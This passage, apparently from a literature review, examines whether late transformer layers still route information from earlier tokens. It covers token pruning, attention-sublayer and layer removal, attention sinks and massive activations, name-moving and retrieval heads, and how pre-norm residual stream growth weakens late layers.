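Late layers could read a small selection of the prompt's tokens instead of all or none of them. *TokenGate* (2026) describes a family of long-prompt methods that rank tokens by attention at a middle layer and pass only the highest-ranked ones to the layers above. These methods would fail badly if late layers often needed tokens that received little attention in the middle layers.

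*FastKV* (2025), one of these methods, reports that the set of important tokens changes quickly from layer to layer up to about layer 15 and then stays largely the same. Dropping the unimportant tokens after that point had little effect on accuracy. This supports the weaker version of claim (a), in which late layers still read earlier tokens but don't start reading new ones. It is also a reason not to drop tokens sooner, since a token that looks unimportant in layer 5 may become important in layer 12.

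The current position also matters more with depth. When *KVComm* (2025) removed or kept individual tokens' vectors in Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-3B, the last token's vector was the most critical in the later layers. The test used multiple-choice questions, which have short answers and don't require the model to return to the prompt to copy or calculate anything.

### Removing attention sublayers

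Other experiments remove attention sublayers entirely and keep the feed-forward layers. In *What Matters in Transformers?*, He, Sun and colleagues (2024) measured how much each sublayer changed the residual stream, using the cosine similarity between the vector before and after each one, and removed those that changed it least. Removing half of Llama-2-70B's attention sublayers lowered its performance by only 2.4%. In the final version of this work, *Uncovering the Redundancy in Transformers via a Unified Study of Layer Dropping* (2026), Llama-3-70B lost 1.8%.

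Smaller models behaved similarly. *Entropy-Based Block Pruning for Efficient Large Language Models* (2025) removed about 12 of the 32 attention sublayers in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B before accuracy began to fall. Removing feed-forward layers reduced accuracy much more. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues, 2026) quotes figures from He, Sun and colleagues in which Mistral's average accuracy fell from 70.3% to 69.7% without eight attention sublayers, and to 53.4% without eight feed-forward layers instead.

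The removed attention sublayers tend to be late, which fits the two-phase account. But removing half of the attention sublayers doesn't cut the connection to earlier tokens, because the other half can still read from them. Skipping attention in every layer above k is a stricter test, and several models failed it. The ranking also has exceptions. In Qwen3 models, only the first attention sublayer stood out as important, so the division between early and late was much weaker than in Llama and Mistral. In Llama 2, *Attention Is All You Need But You Don't Need All Of It* (2024) found that the last layer changed the stream more than any other.

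Low-impact attention may not be a result of training. He, Sun and colleagues found the same redundancy throughout training and in models with random weights. They attribute it to attention that falls on few tokens, token vectors that have become too similar, and attention outputs that are small compared with the residual stream. A high cosine similarity between a sublayer's input and output is therefore not evidence of a learned division of labour.

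Accuracy also does not capture all of the damage. Tropeano and colleagues removed up to 16 attention sublayers from five models and tested them on eight classification tasks. Calibration, or how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right, often got worse even when accuracy held.

This result complicates the frame–precision account. If removing a model's late attention leaves its answers the same but makes its confidence less reliable, then late attention helps set precision. Claim (c), that late layers adjust confidence more than content, could then be true while claim (a) is false. However, calibration fluctuated as the researchers removed more sublayers, which looks more like general disturbance than the steady loss of one refining step. Training a model without late attention, as Agarwal and colleagues did on the hidden-state task, avoids most of that disturbance.

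### Late attention in multi-step reasoning

Most of the favourable results for removing attention come from tasks in which the model chooses among fixed options. Tasks that require a written solution are more demanding. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) removed a quarter of a Llama model's layers and retrained it. The model recovered about 90% of its original performance on classification but only 63% on generation.

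Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, found a similar contrast by depth. Only the first few layers of Llama-3.1-8B were critical for looking up a stored value by its key, but on GSM8K, middle and deep layers mattered too. In layer 35 of Qwen3-8B, the last of its 36 layers, removing a single head lowered accuracy by about 60 percentage points for certain heads but had little effect for most others.

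Such a large effect from removing one head in the last layer is hard to reconcile with late attention being redundant, but it does not show that the head uses information from earlier tokens. If the head normally adds a large constant to the stream, removing it would distort every token the model generates, because only one feed-forward layer remains to correct the change. Replacing the head's output with its average, rather than removing it, would test whether the missing constant explains the effect.

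Struniawski (2026), in *Breakdown of Autoregressive Multi-Step Reasoning Under Concentrated vs. Diffuse Attention Head Dropout*, intermittently silenced attention heads in the upper half of two models as the models solved 250 GSM8K problems. One condition spread the silencing across the whole solution. The other silenced about 40% of the upper heads together for a few consecutive tokens. Both conditions removed nearly the same share of the upper heads' activity, about 6%.

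| Model | Intact | Scattered losses | Concentrated losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 93.6% | 91.2% | 78.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.2% | 84.0% | 76.8% |

Late heads can apparently compensate for one another when a few are missing, but not when many are. A brief failure can also have lasting effects, because a wrong number stays in the text and later steps build on it. In Qwen3-8B, most failed solutions still reached a properly formatted answer, so the errors arose in the intermediate steps.

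The size of the difference is uncertain because each problem had only one random schedule of silenced heads. On a subset of 100 problems, changing the schedule widened the gap between concentrated and scattered losses from 6 to 17 points in Qwen3-8B and narrowed it from 5 to 2 points in Llama-3.1-8B. Silencing whole heads also removes the information they read from the current token, so the lost accuracy may not come entirely from cutting later layers off from earlier tokens.

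## How attention patterns change with depth

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues measured attention layer by layer in models with 410 million to 120 billion parameters and proposed an account called Mix–Compress–Refine. In roughly the first 20% of layers, heads spread their attention over many tokens. From about 20% to 85% of the depth, most heads give much of their attention to the first token, which acts as an attention sink, and little information moves between positions. In the remaining layers, many heads attend sharply to a few positions, often the current token or the one before it.

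The percentages are approximate, and in some models the mixing phase lasts only one layer. But the phase ends abruptly, with average attention entropy falling from 0.7–0.75 to 0.3–0.4 on the researchers' scale.

### How one token stops the mixing

The middle phase begins when one or two early feed-forward layers add very large values, called massive activations, to a few entries of the first token's vector. These values increase the vector's norm by a factor of 10³ to 10⁴. Because the residual stream is a running sum, they remain until a later layer cancels them.

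Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced this process in Llama and Qwen models. For the affected entries, the feed-forward layer's output is approximately

outputₖ ≈ λₖ (s·h)²

Here h is the normalised input, s is a direction that all the affected entries share, and λₖ is a very large number. The output is huge when the input points along s and very small for almost any other input. The first token reliably points along s because it can attend only to itself, so early attention transforms it in the same way whatever text follows. More than 98% of the tokens in seven models' vocabularies developed massive activations when the researchers put them in first position.

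The next sublayer normalises this vector. Since a few entries are thousands of times larger than the rest, rescaling shrinks everything else almost to zero and leaves nearly the same vector for every text. The first token's key is therefore almost constant, and a head can learn queries that match it by default. Softmax forces a head's weights to sum to 1, even when no token holds information useful to that head. Putting the weight on the first token then does no harm, because its value vector is close to zero and adds almost nothing to the stream.

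The end of the middle phase is less clear than its start. In Llama 2 7B, Sun and colleagues found that the massive activations vanish only in layer 31 of 32, well after the 85% mark. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues describe a more gradual change, in which the other tokens' vectors start to grow at 40% to 60% of the depth and slowly catch up with the first token's.

### Why the representations look compressed

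Suppose a matrix X has one row for each token's vector. Its largest singular value, σ₁, measures how much of the matrix lies along a single direction. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues proved that

σ₁² ≥ M + αR

M is the squared length of the first token's vector, and R is the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. The number α, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the others line up with the first. The dominant direction accounts for at least the whole of the first token's vector plus the part of the other vectors that lies along it. This is because the squared projections of all the token vectors onto the first token's direction sum to exactly M + αR, and the sum for the dominant direction must be at least as large.

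The total squared length is M + R, so the dominant direction's share is at least (M + αR)/(M + R). With 1,000 tokens, if the first vector is 100 times as long as each of the others, M is 10,000 times the squared length of one of the others and R is 999 times. Even if α is zero, the dominant direction holds at least 91% of the total. If the first vector is 1,000 times as long, the share is at least 99.9%. In the middle layers of Pythia-410M, the bound nearly equals the measured value.

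The same arithmetic weakens the claim that the middle layers compress information. One very long row can make the matrix look one-dimensional, even if the other 999 vectors are as varied as before. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* because they left out the first token. They collected vectors at the last position while models solved maths problems, and these vectors also occupied fewer dimensions in the middle layers.

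### Removing the massive activations

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues tested whether the first token's growth causes the sinks by removing the first feed-forward layer's contribution to that token in LLaMA3 8B. The sink rate, which is the share of heads that give the first token at least 30% of their attention on average, fell from 0.85–1.0 to 0. The entropy of the representation matrix stayed near 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02. They describe this entropy both as normalised and as measured in bits. If it is normalised, 0.5 is half the maximum, so the representation is far from compressed.

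Li (2026), in *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning*, fixed the three largest entries of the residual stream at ordinary values in three models. Average attention to the first token fell from 0.675 to 0.049 in Llama-3-8B, stayed at about 0.55 in GPT-2, and rose from 0.640 to 0.713 in Pythia-410M. This is good evidence of a causal link between these large entries and attention to the first token in Llama-3-8B, but the link does not hold in every model.

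The intervention also broke the models. Llama's loss rose from 3.2 to 14.1 nats, higher than the 11.8 nats it would get by assigning equal probability to all 128,256 tokens in its vocabulary. Its sinks therefore disappeared when the model had stopped working, although fixing three random entries did almost no harm.

Training new models avoids this problem. Sun and colleagues trained variants of a 7-billion-parameter Llama-style model on 100 billion tokens each. The last column shows perplexity, a measure of prediction error for which lower is better.

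| Change to the model or its training | Largest activation | Heads with a sink | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,818 | 46.0% | 10.1 |
| Extra normalisation after each sublayer | 520 | 44.7% | 9.8 |
| A bounded function of each entry in place of normalisation | 153 | 61.0% | 10.0 |
| Loss counted only from about the 1,000th token on | 38,470 | 13.0% | 10.1 |
| An input-dependent gate on attention outputs | 202 | 4.5% | 10.0 |

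Extra normalisation nearly removed the massive activations but left the sinks in place. Counting the loss only at late positions made the activations ten times larger and left far fewer sinks. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) cites another experiment in which sinks survived, this time after the gradients on the value pathway were weakened. Sinks and massive activations therefore occur together because of the standard design and training recipe, and neither requires the other. Of the two, the sinks matter for routing because they reduce mixing.

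### Sinks let attention weights set magnitude

A sink also gives a head a way to control the size of its output through its attention weights. If the sink's value is zero and it receives a share s of the attention, the head's output is

o = (1 − s) × (weighted average of the other tokens' values)

A head that puts 90% of its attention on the sink passes on a tenth of the weighted average of the other tokens' values. If the sink's share falls to 80%, the other tokens' contribution to the output doubles, even though their values and their weights relative to one another stay the same.

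The last row of the table supports this interpretation. The gate multiplies attention outputs by numbers computed from the current vector, so the model can reduce a head's output directly. With this gate, almost all the sinks disappeared, while a gate that did not depend on the input left 42% of heads with sinks. Sun and colleagues conclude that sinks are a learned substitute for an input-dependent gate.

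Heads with attention sinks are a problem for the frame–precision account, which assigns routing to the attention weights and precision to the values. In these heads, the weights determine both which tokens contribute and how strongly. Such a head could refine the model's confidence by changing only its attention weights, and someone who saw only the attention map would record this as a change in routing.

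### What resumes in the last layers

Mix–Compress–Refine places the broadest mixing in the early layers, which fits claim (a), that routing settles early in depth. But it also holds that selective attention resumes in the last 15% of layers, after a long stretch in which most heads do little. If so, attention has not settled by the middle of the stack.

How much this counts against the claim depends on which patterns appear. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found identity heads, which attend to the current token, and previous-token heads. Identity heads move no information between positions, so they are fully compatible with claim (a). Previous-token heads move information from the preceding token, but the source depends only on position, and an early layer could have made the same connection. The positional patterns are therefore weaker evidence against early routing than the word "resumes"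 suggests.

The researchers ran 20,000 educational web texts through the model and compared those that produced the strongest and weakest attention sinks. Early layers mixed information by almost the same amount in both groups, but attention to the sink differed in the middle and last layers. Early layers therefore seem to mix by a similar amount whatever the text, while later layers seem to adjust how much they take in. The comparison doesn't show whether the early heads attend to the same positions in every text.

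Some heads look idle until a particular pattern appears in the text. Induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, give most of their attention to the first token on ordinary text. For three of them, in layers 5, 7 and 8 of GPT-2, the share is 79% to 97%. When Li gave the three models a random sequence followed by an exact copy, their induction heads put 84% to 93% of their attention on the matching place in the first copy. Averages over ordinary text therefore understate how much routing the middle layers can do.

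The overall layout appears early in training. In Pythia models, sinks, massive activations and compression were all present by step 1,000 of 143,000. This general pattern fits claim (b), that routing settles early in training, but individual heads may keep changing long after the three phases are visible. Sun and colleagues found sinks in 46% of heads after training on 100 billion tokens and in 63% after training on 200 billion.

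### Heads that fetch information late

Studies of individual heads give clearer examples of late routing. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, examined how GPT-2 small completes sentences that name two people, say Mary and John, then name John a second time and break off just before the name of the person to whom he gives a drink. The right continuation is "Mary", which the model prefers to "John" in 99.3% of such sentences. The researchers identified 26 heads that do most of the work, in three main steps:

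1. Heads at the second "John" detect that the name has appeared before.
2. Heads at the last position read this signal and write it into the residual stream, where it changes the queries of later heads.
3. Three name-moving heads, two in layer 9 and one in layer 10, attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. The model's layers run from 0 to 11, so all three are in the last quarter.

To test these links, the researchers replaced the signal along one path at a time with the signal from a sentence containing three unrelated names. Replacing the signal that goes directly from the name-moving heads to the output sharply reduced the lead of "Mary" over "John". So did replacing the signal from the second-step heads to the name-moving heads' queries.

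This example counts against claim (a) more directly than the positional heads do. In layers 9 and 10, the last position retrieves the answer from an earlier token. This could not happen much sooner, because the right source can't be identified until the model has detected that "John" is repeated. The same constraint applies to any task in which the right source depends on an intermediate result, and the more layers the earlier steps take, the later the final retrieval happens.

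The value pathway of these late heads mostly copies the name they attend to. When Wang and colleagues passed a name's vector through a head's value and output matrices, the same name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The more attention a head gives a name, the more it tends to raise that name's score, with a correlation above 0.81. Two other late heads attend to names and lower their scores. Wang and colleagues suggest that these negative heads make the prediction less confident to avoid a large penalty when the model is wrong. If so, late attention adjusts the model's confidence in the answer as well as supplying it.

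The circuit also includes backup heads that start copying names when the usual ones are removed. This may explain why removing scattered late heads does little damage, while removing a concentrated group of them does more. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) found the same type of circuit in GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers, including a negative head in layer 19. The paper also argues that part of the circuit is a general mechanism for copying one item from a list of options.

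In larger models, researchers have found retrieval heads, which copy from distant text. The standard test is to hide a short answer in a long, irrelevant document and ask the model for it. A head's score reflects how often it copies while the model writes the answer (*From Interpretability to Performance*, 2026). According to *DySCO* (2026), typically fewer than 5% of heads are retrieval heads.

*Full Attention Strikes Back* (2026) scored every head in two 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 models for retrieval and found the high-scoring heads almost exclusively in the second half of the layers. It attributes this to token vectors being more stable and meaningful there, which makes distant tokens easier to match. The second half covers much more than the last 15% of layers, so some retrieval happens in the phase where, according to Mix–Compress–Refine, mixing has halted.

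The heads that retrieve information also change from one generated token to the next. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (2026) found that removing the heads active at a given step severely damaged performance and that other retrieval heads could not replace them. A fixed list of retrieval heads, chosen by averaging over many steps, will therefore miss some of the late routing.

### Finding an item and using it

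If attention weights limit precision, sharper attention should make answers more accurate. Gong (2026), in *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, tested this with the N-back task, in which a model reads letters one at a time and reports whether each matches the letter N places earlier. In the sequence r, t, k, r, the last r is not a match at N = 2, because the letter two places earlier is t. The first r is a lure, a repeated letter at the wrong distance.

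All 15 pretrained models, with 70 million to 14 billion parameters, got worse as N increased. Gong measured performance with d′, the distance between a model's typical responses to matches and non-matches divided by their spread, so a d′ of 0 is chance performance. The median d′ fell from 2.57 at N = 1 to 0.91 at N = 4.

When the models missed a true match, their most important heads attended more to a neighbouring item than to the correct one only 7% to 16% of the time. By this measure the heads had usually located the match, but the measure is lenient, since weights of 0.34 on the correct item and 0.33 on each neighbour would pass. Interventions on the models provide a stricter test.

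| Intervention | Median change in d′ |
|---|---|
| Sharpen the attention of the top three heads | +0.05 |
| Flatten the attention of the same heads | −0.32 |
| Replace the outputs of the top ten heads with averages | −0.93 |
| Halve the letter information in all earlier items except the target | +0.60 |
| Remove a random set of directions of the same size | −0.03 |

The models need these heads, and spreading their attention more widely hurts performance, but sharpening it further would help little. Most of the available improvement comes from weakening the content of the other letters, which many heads in many layers add to the residual stream. The routing is mostly right and the errors arise in how the model uses the content, which fits one part of the frame–precision account.

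These results do not fit the idea that late layers make the answer more exact. In 27% to 43% of misses, the attention heads' outputs pointed to the right answer, but later layers lost it. A linear probe could also distinguish matches from lures almost perfectly in the middle layers, but this information faded towards the output, and the models' answers barely reflected the difference.

In 91% to 96% of lure errors, by contrast, a neighbouring item, usually the lure, received more attention than the target. Gong argues that this is not a failure of precision, because the heads search for the repeated letter, which is at the lure's position. On this account, the model then fails to use its information about distance. This is plausible, but it means attention alone would not have selected the right position in these cases.

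In networks with a single attention layer and no residual stream, the attention weights do limit the answer's precision. A weighted average with fixed weights cannot show whether two letters are equal, so the comparison has to happen in the weights. When Gong forced trained one-layer models to attend to exactly the two letters that mattered, d′ fell to within 0.07 of zero. With a second layer, one head can copy the earlier letter to the current position, and later computation can compare the two directly. Two-layer models with learned position codes reached a d′ of 6.4 to 7.2 at every N, compared with 2.15 to 2.67 for the one-layer models. Precision may therefore depend this heavily on attention weights only in very shallow networks.

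### Routing in the outer layers

Zhang and colleagues propose a different division, in which the outer layers preserve and route information and the middle layers turn it into abstract rules. They recorded the size of each head's output at every step while Qwen3-8B solved ten maths problems. For each pair of heads, they then estimated how much information about the next step was available from either head alone and how much required both. They classed heads with more of the first kind as preserving information and those with more of the second as combining it. The combining heads were concentrated in the middle layers.

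The evidence about abstraction is stronger than the evidence about routing. The researchers wrote sequences that follow the same rule in different words, such as "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil". A classifier trained to recognise the rule in one set of words transferred best to the other when it read the updates from middle layers, where individual words were harder to identify. In Gemma3-12B, removing the combining heads reduced accuracy more than removing random heads did, and removing the preserving heads reduced it the least.

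These measurements don't use attention weights, so the claim that outer layers route information is an interpretation of the score. Two heads whose outputs grow and shrink together may be routing the same information, but they may also be responding to something else, such as punctuation.

The study also seems to conflict with Mix–Compress–Refine, which describes most middle-layer heads as nearly inactive. But the researchers rescaled every head's record to the same average and spread before comparing them, so a head that gives 95% of its attention to a sink, and therefore has a tiny output, counts as much as one that writes a large vector. Both accounts could be true if most middle heads contribute little in total but their small contributions vary in informative ways.

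### Measure, task or model

Much of the disagreement comes from how attention is measured. Mix–Compress–Refine relies on averages over all the heads in a layer, while the studies of name-moving and retrieval heads focus on a few exceptional heads. In GPT-2 small, three of the 144 heads move the name. If 30 of the 32 heads in a layer attend to the sink, the average will suggest that mixing has stopped even if the other two retrieve the answer. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues also measured the total attention each token receives. That measure detects sinks but gives identity heads a score of zero, so it cannot distinguish the late patterns either.

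The task also affects whether late layers need earlier tokens. Completing the sentence about Mary, finding a hidden answer and continuing a repeated sequence all require the model to copy something from the text, which favours late fetching. Naming a country's capital involves no copying, and the model could do it without its late layers using earlier tokens. A model can therefore have retrieval heads in its upper layers and still pass a blocking test if the task doesn't need them.

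Differences between models explain some of the remaining conflict. Gemma 7B starts with long vectors for every token and creates the imbalance by shrinking all except the first token's. It also has identity heads in both early and late layers. Bloom 1.7B returns to broad attention in its last layers. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues attribute this to Bloom lacking rotary position encoding, which helps the other models form sharp positional heads.

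That explanation is incomplete. In *Attention Projection Mixing with Exogenous Anchors*, Su (2026) trained a standard model with about 450 million parameters and rotary encoding, and its attention entropy also rose suddenly at the end. Su takes this as confirmation of the three phases, but sharp attention in late layers should keep entropy low. The two findings are compatible if late heads shift from a single attention sink to a few useful tokens. A head that shifts from one token to two equally weighted tokens is still selective, but its entropy rises from 0 to 1 bit. A return to broad mixing would also raise entropy, so only the attention maps of individual heads could show which happened in Su's model.

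## Skipping, deleting and swapping whole layers

Deleting a whole layer removes its attention and feed-forward sublayers together, so it cannot separate the effect of routing from the effect of the computation that follows. It does test claim (c), that late layers adjust confidence or magnitude more than content. If a late layer changes only confidence, the model should still favour the same next token without it.

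In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) deleted single layers and swapped neighbouring ones in four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, which have 12 to 48 layers and up to 6.9 billion parameters. Without retraining, the altered models kept 72% to 95% of their original top predictions. The first layer was an exception in every model, because deleting or moving it left the model very uncertain about every token. Swapping the last two layers did similar damage in some models, though not in GPT-2.

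Swapping layers in the middle of the stack did less harm than deleting them. Lad and colleagues take this as a sign that some layers' operations work in either order, which would be unlikely if each layer depended on the exact output of the one below.

These figures only partly support claim (c). At 72% agreement, removing one layer changes the top prediction itself, not just its confidence, in 28% of cases. In some of those cases, the top two tokens probably had nearly equal probabilities, but the agreement rate doesn't show how many.

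### Four proposed stages

To explain why the ends of the stack are more sensitive than the middle, Lad and colleagues proposed that models work in four stages. They looked for signs of these stages in 16 models from five families.

| Stage | Approximate depth | Proposed work |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | First few layers | Combine neighbouring tokens into words and names |
| Feature engineering | Up to the midpoint | Build up meanings and facts |
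| Prediction ensembling | Midpoint to about 90% | Turn these features into candidates for the next token |
| Residual sharpening | Last 10% or so | Remove leftover features and unlikely candidates |

The evidence for the first stage comes from attention. A head in layer 2 of Pythia 2.8B joins the pieces of long words such as "refurbishments", with the last piece attending most strongly to the first. On average, early heads attend mostly to nearby tokens, and this preference weakens with depth. Csordás and colleagues point out that the weakening could mean later heads attend to more distant tokens. Attention sinks would also produce this weakening, since a head that attends to the first token gives less weight to nearby ones. The trend therefore doesn't show that routing ends early.

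For the second stage, the researchers trained linear probes to detect whether a word such as "bank" has the same meaning in two sentences. The probes worked best in the middle layers, where the logit lens still showed very uncertain predictions. These layers apparently encoded the word's meaning but had not yet turned it into a next-token prediction.

The evidence for the last two stages comes from individual neurons in the feed-forward layers. A prediction neuron has output weights that strongly raise the logits of a few tokens, and a suppression neuron has weights that strongly lower them. Prediction neurons appear around the midpoint of the network and are most common at about 85% of its depth. Suppression neurons outnumber them in the final layers. This classification uses only the weights, so it shows what a neuron could do to the output but not how often it does so.

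Lad and colleagues also repeated each layer once within blocks of five layers. Repeating layers in the second half made the final prediction more confident, and repeating those at 80% to 90% of the depth also raised benchmark scores. Accuracy can rise only if some answers change, so repeating layers at that depth did more than make the model more confident in answers it had already chosen.

In this account, only the last stage resembles claim (c). The third stage, which covers most of the second half, selects the candidates. Lad and colleagues describe the boundaries as approximate and note that one layer can belong to several stages.

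### Late layers work side by side

Csordás and colleagues examined the same question, mainly in Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, but also in smaller and larger Llama models and three Qwen 3 models. Their main results come from only 10 GSM8K problems.

A layer's output can be compared with the residual stream it joins by dividing the length of the output vector by the length of the residual vector. In Llama 3.1 70B, this ratio stayed fairly steady through the first half of the layers, dropped sharply near the middle and rose again in the last few layers. The drop was largest for attention.

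They then measured the cosine between each output and the stream. A value near zero suggests that the layer adds something new, a negative value suggests that it erases part of the stream, and a positive value suggests that it strengthens what is already there. The cosine was near zero in the first layer, mostly positive in the next few, and mostly negative for the rest of the first half, then turned positive around the middle. The other Llama and Qwen models showed a similar pattern.

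When a layer adds a feature while strengthening old ones, the measure detects only the strengthening, so it can miss new information. The final normalisation removes the residual stream's overall length, so late layers can affect the prediction only by strengthening some features more than others.

The researchers next skipped one layer at a time and measured how much the output of each later layer changed. Later outputs changed considerably when the skipped layer was in the first half of the model, but little when it was in the second half. The researchers used the largest change across all positions and problems, so late layers depended only weakly on each other even where that dependence was strongest.

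Yet skipping a late layer changed the model's current prediction about as much as skipping an early one. Late layers therefore matter, but each contributes to the prediction largely independently of the others. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half of the layers refines the probabilities of the next token. Their measure of change, the distance between the two sets of probabilities, doesn't distinguish a change in confidence from a change in the answer. If the leading token falls from 90% to 60% and a rival rises from 10% to 40%, the distance is 0.42 and the answer stays the same, whereas a shift from 60/40 to 40/60 changes the answer with a distance of only 0.28.

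By contrast, skipping second-half layers only at earlier positions had little effect on later tokens, except for a few layers at the very top.

In Qwen 3 32B, by contrast, the early layers seemed to collect information without building on what earlier positions had computed. Most exchange between positions began around layer 40 of 64, and a single layer moved much of the information. This late routing counts against claim (a), that routing settles early in depth.

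### Harder problems did not use more layers

A model that solves a problem in steps in one pass through its layers needs later layers for later steps. Csordás and colleagues looked for this in several ways. On individual prompts, they replaced one token's vector at one layer with an average vector, erasing its specific content, and measured the effect on the answer. In an arithmetic problem, Llama 3.1 8B and 70B used every token until about the middle of the stack and hardly used them afterwards. Numbers needed for later steps did not stay important for longer than those needed for earlier steps. The result was less clear for a two-hop question, which requires one fact to find another, but the second half of the layers again had little effect. The Qwen 3 models used more of their layers, but the number of layers they used did not depend on the step.

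These results favour claim (a) for short problems, because the later layers no longer needed to read the earlier tokens. They are weaker evidence that the model takes no intermediate steps. The final position could copy all the numbers early and combine them later, so erasing the original tokens in late layers would do no harm.

The researchers also computed a depth score, the average layer number weighted by each layer's influence:

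d = Σ l·eₗ / Σ eₗ

Here eₗ is the influence of layer l on computation at future positions. The score did not rise with the difficulty of problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics, or with the number of hops in questions from MQuAKE. Each level had 20 examples. But the score counts only effects on future tokens, so it would miss extra work that late layers do for the current token. Late layers depend weakly on one another, which is better evidence against long chains of steps in the second half of the network.

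Training can change this behaviour. Csordás and colleagues trained 244-million-parameter transformers from scratch on arithmetic. In the few examples they inspected, these models used more layers for later steps, especially when trained to predict only the answer, not the question. The effect was stronger in MoEUT, a design that reuses the same layers. On one set of longer multiplication and division problems, training to predict only the answer raised MoEUT's accuracy from 36% to 63%, and the standard design's from 41% to 48%. Fine-tuning Llama 3.2 3B on the same kind of arithmetic only slightly changed how it used its layers, mostly at the last one or two tokens before the answer.

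### Deeper models may stretch the same computation

If late layers mainly refine, a deeper model might do the same work as a shallow one in smaller steps. To test this, Csordás and colleagues fitted linear maps from every layer of Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which has 28 layers, to every layer of the 48-layer Qwen 2.5 14B. Layers at the same relative depth, such as the two models' midpoints, matched best. The researchers infer that the larger model spreads the smaller one's computation over more layers.

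Some match of this kind would appear anyway, because both models start from the same tokens and end by predicting the same text. Their first layers should therefore resemble each other, and so should their last. The result shows which layers match best, but even the best match can miss computations that only the larger model performs. The result also comes from a single pair of models.

The extra layers do help. Among 132 models on a public leaderboard, deeper models scored higher even after the researchers controlled for width.

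### What a "small adjustment" means

In these studies, a small adjustment is a layer output that is short compared with the residual stream vector. Suppose a layer adds an update of length 1 at right angles to that vector.

| Length of the vector | New length | Change in direction |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.24 | 27° |
| 20 | 20.02 | 2.9° |

The layer adds the same update in both cases, but the longer vector hardly turns. The update would need a length of 10 to turn it by 27°.

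Even the small turn can determine which token the model predicts. Suppose the final normalisation gives the vector a length of 100, which is typical for a stream with 10,000 entries. The update then contributes about 5 units in its own direction. If each unit adds 0.5 to the difference between two tokens' logits, the difference grows by 2.5. Two tokens with probabilities of 50% each would move to 92% and 8%.

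A small adjustment does not necessarily improve precision. A change from 50% to 92%, for example, may move a prediction further from the correct probability. Csordás and colleagues compare intermediate predictions with the model's final output, so "refining" in their study means getting closer to that output, whether or not it is correct.

### Growth of the residual stream

The example also suggests a rival explanation for why late layers have weak effects. Most current language models are pre-norm, meaning they normalise the input to each sublayer but not the residual stream itself. The stream can therefore grow with depth, which by default makes the outputs of late layers small relative to it.

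*Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) derives how fast the residual stream grows with depth. If L layers each add an independent vector of length 1, their squared lengths add up, so the stream's expected squared length is L. A new layer needs an output of length about √L to overwrite the stream's existing contents. An output of length 1 is half as long as the stream after 4 layers, but only 16% as long after 40 and 11% after 80.

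This simple model predicts that contributions fall steeply in the early layers and then gradually level off. In Llama 3.1 70B, they stay steady through the first half and drop suddenly in the middle. Independent updates would also have a cosine of about zero with the stream at every depth, so the simple model can't explain why the cosine changes sign. The stream's growth probably explains part of why late layers are weak, but training must have produced the abrupt transition.

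*Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) gives the stream's growth a larger role. Like Csordás and colleagues, it argues that weight decay, the penalty on large weights, discourages late layers from compensating with longer outputs. It adds that if they do compensate, the stream grows faster, worsening the problem for the layers above.

Growth can also make neighbouring layers look redundant when they are not. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, measured how similar a model's states are at different layers and turned the result into a single number. It equals 1 if all L states are the same and L if they are unrelated. Even if every layer adds something entirely new, the number is only

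2L / (L + 1)

which is 1.94 for a model with 32 layers. Under their similarity measure, the states after layers 30 and 31 would be 30/31, or 97%, alike, simply because they share the first 30 updates.

Fifteen of the 16 models that Gahtan and colleagues tested scored 20% to 44% below this reference value. They attribute most of the gap to layers whose outputs resemble one another, and warn against reading a low score as proof that a model wastes its layers. In three OLMo-2 models, the gap was present at the first checkpoints after training began and stayed nearly constant, while in Pythia-1.4B it shrank from 44% to 26%.

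### The curse of depth

*The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2025) is named for the weak contribution of late layers, which it attributes to pre-norm. The researchers removed one layer at a time from Qwen3-8B, LLaMA2-13B and DeepSeek-7B and tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. For many layers beyond the 18th, removal lowered the score only slightly.

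Removing a layer can shift a model's probabilities without lowering its MMLU score, because the score depends only on which of four options the model chooses. This may explain why the MMLU result seems to contradict the finding that late layers matter as much as early ones for the current prediction. If so, the two results together favour claim (c).

BERT-Large, an older model, showed the opposite pattern, with its late layers mattering most. It is post-norm, meaning it normalises the stream after each addition, which prevents the growth. BERT differs from the others in many ways, so Sun and colleagues also trained two small Llama-style models, with 130 million parameters, that differed only in where they normalise. In the post-norm model, the late layers were critical and the early ones could be removed with little harm. In the pre-norm model, removing most layers after the first barely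 affected performance. This is good evidence that the placement of normalisation affects which layers matter, at least in small models.

Sun and colleagues' theoretical explanation is less secure. In a pre-norm model, a layer's influence on the stream shrinks as σ, the typical size of the stream's entries, grows. They show that if the variance σ² grows exponentially with depth, very deep layers pass their input on almost unchanged. But their formula multiplies the variance by about 1 + 1/σ at each layer, which adds only σ to it. Taken literally, the formula makes the variance grow roughly as the square of the depth, not exponentially, as their conclusion requires. The derivation also assumes that vectors and weights are independent and random, which does not stay true during training.

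### Making late layers do more

Sun and colleagues propose LayerNorm Scaling, which multiplies the normalised input of layer l by 1/√l. They report that it lowers training loss in models with 130 million to 7 billion parameters and makes late layers more distinct.

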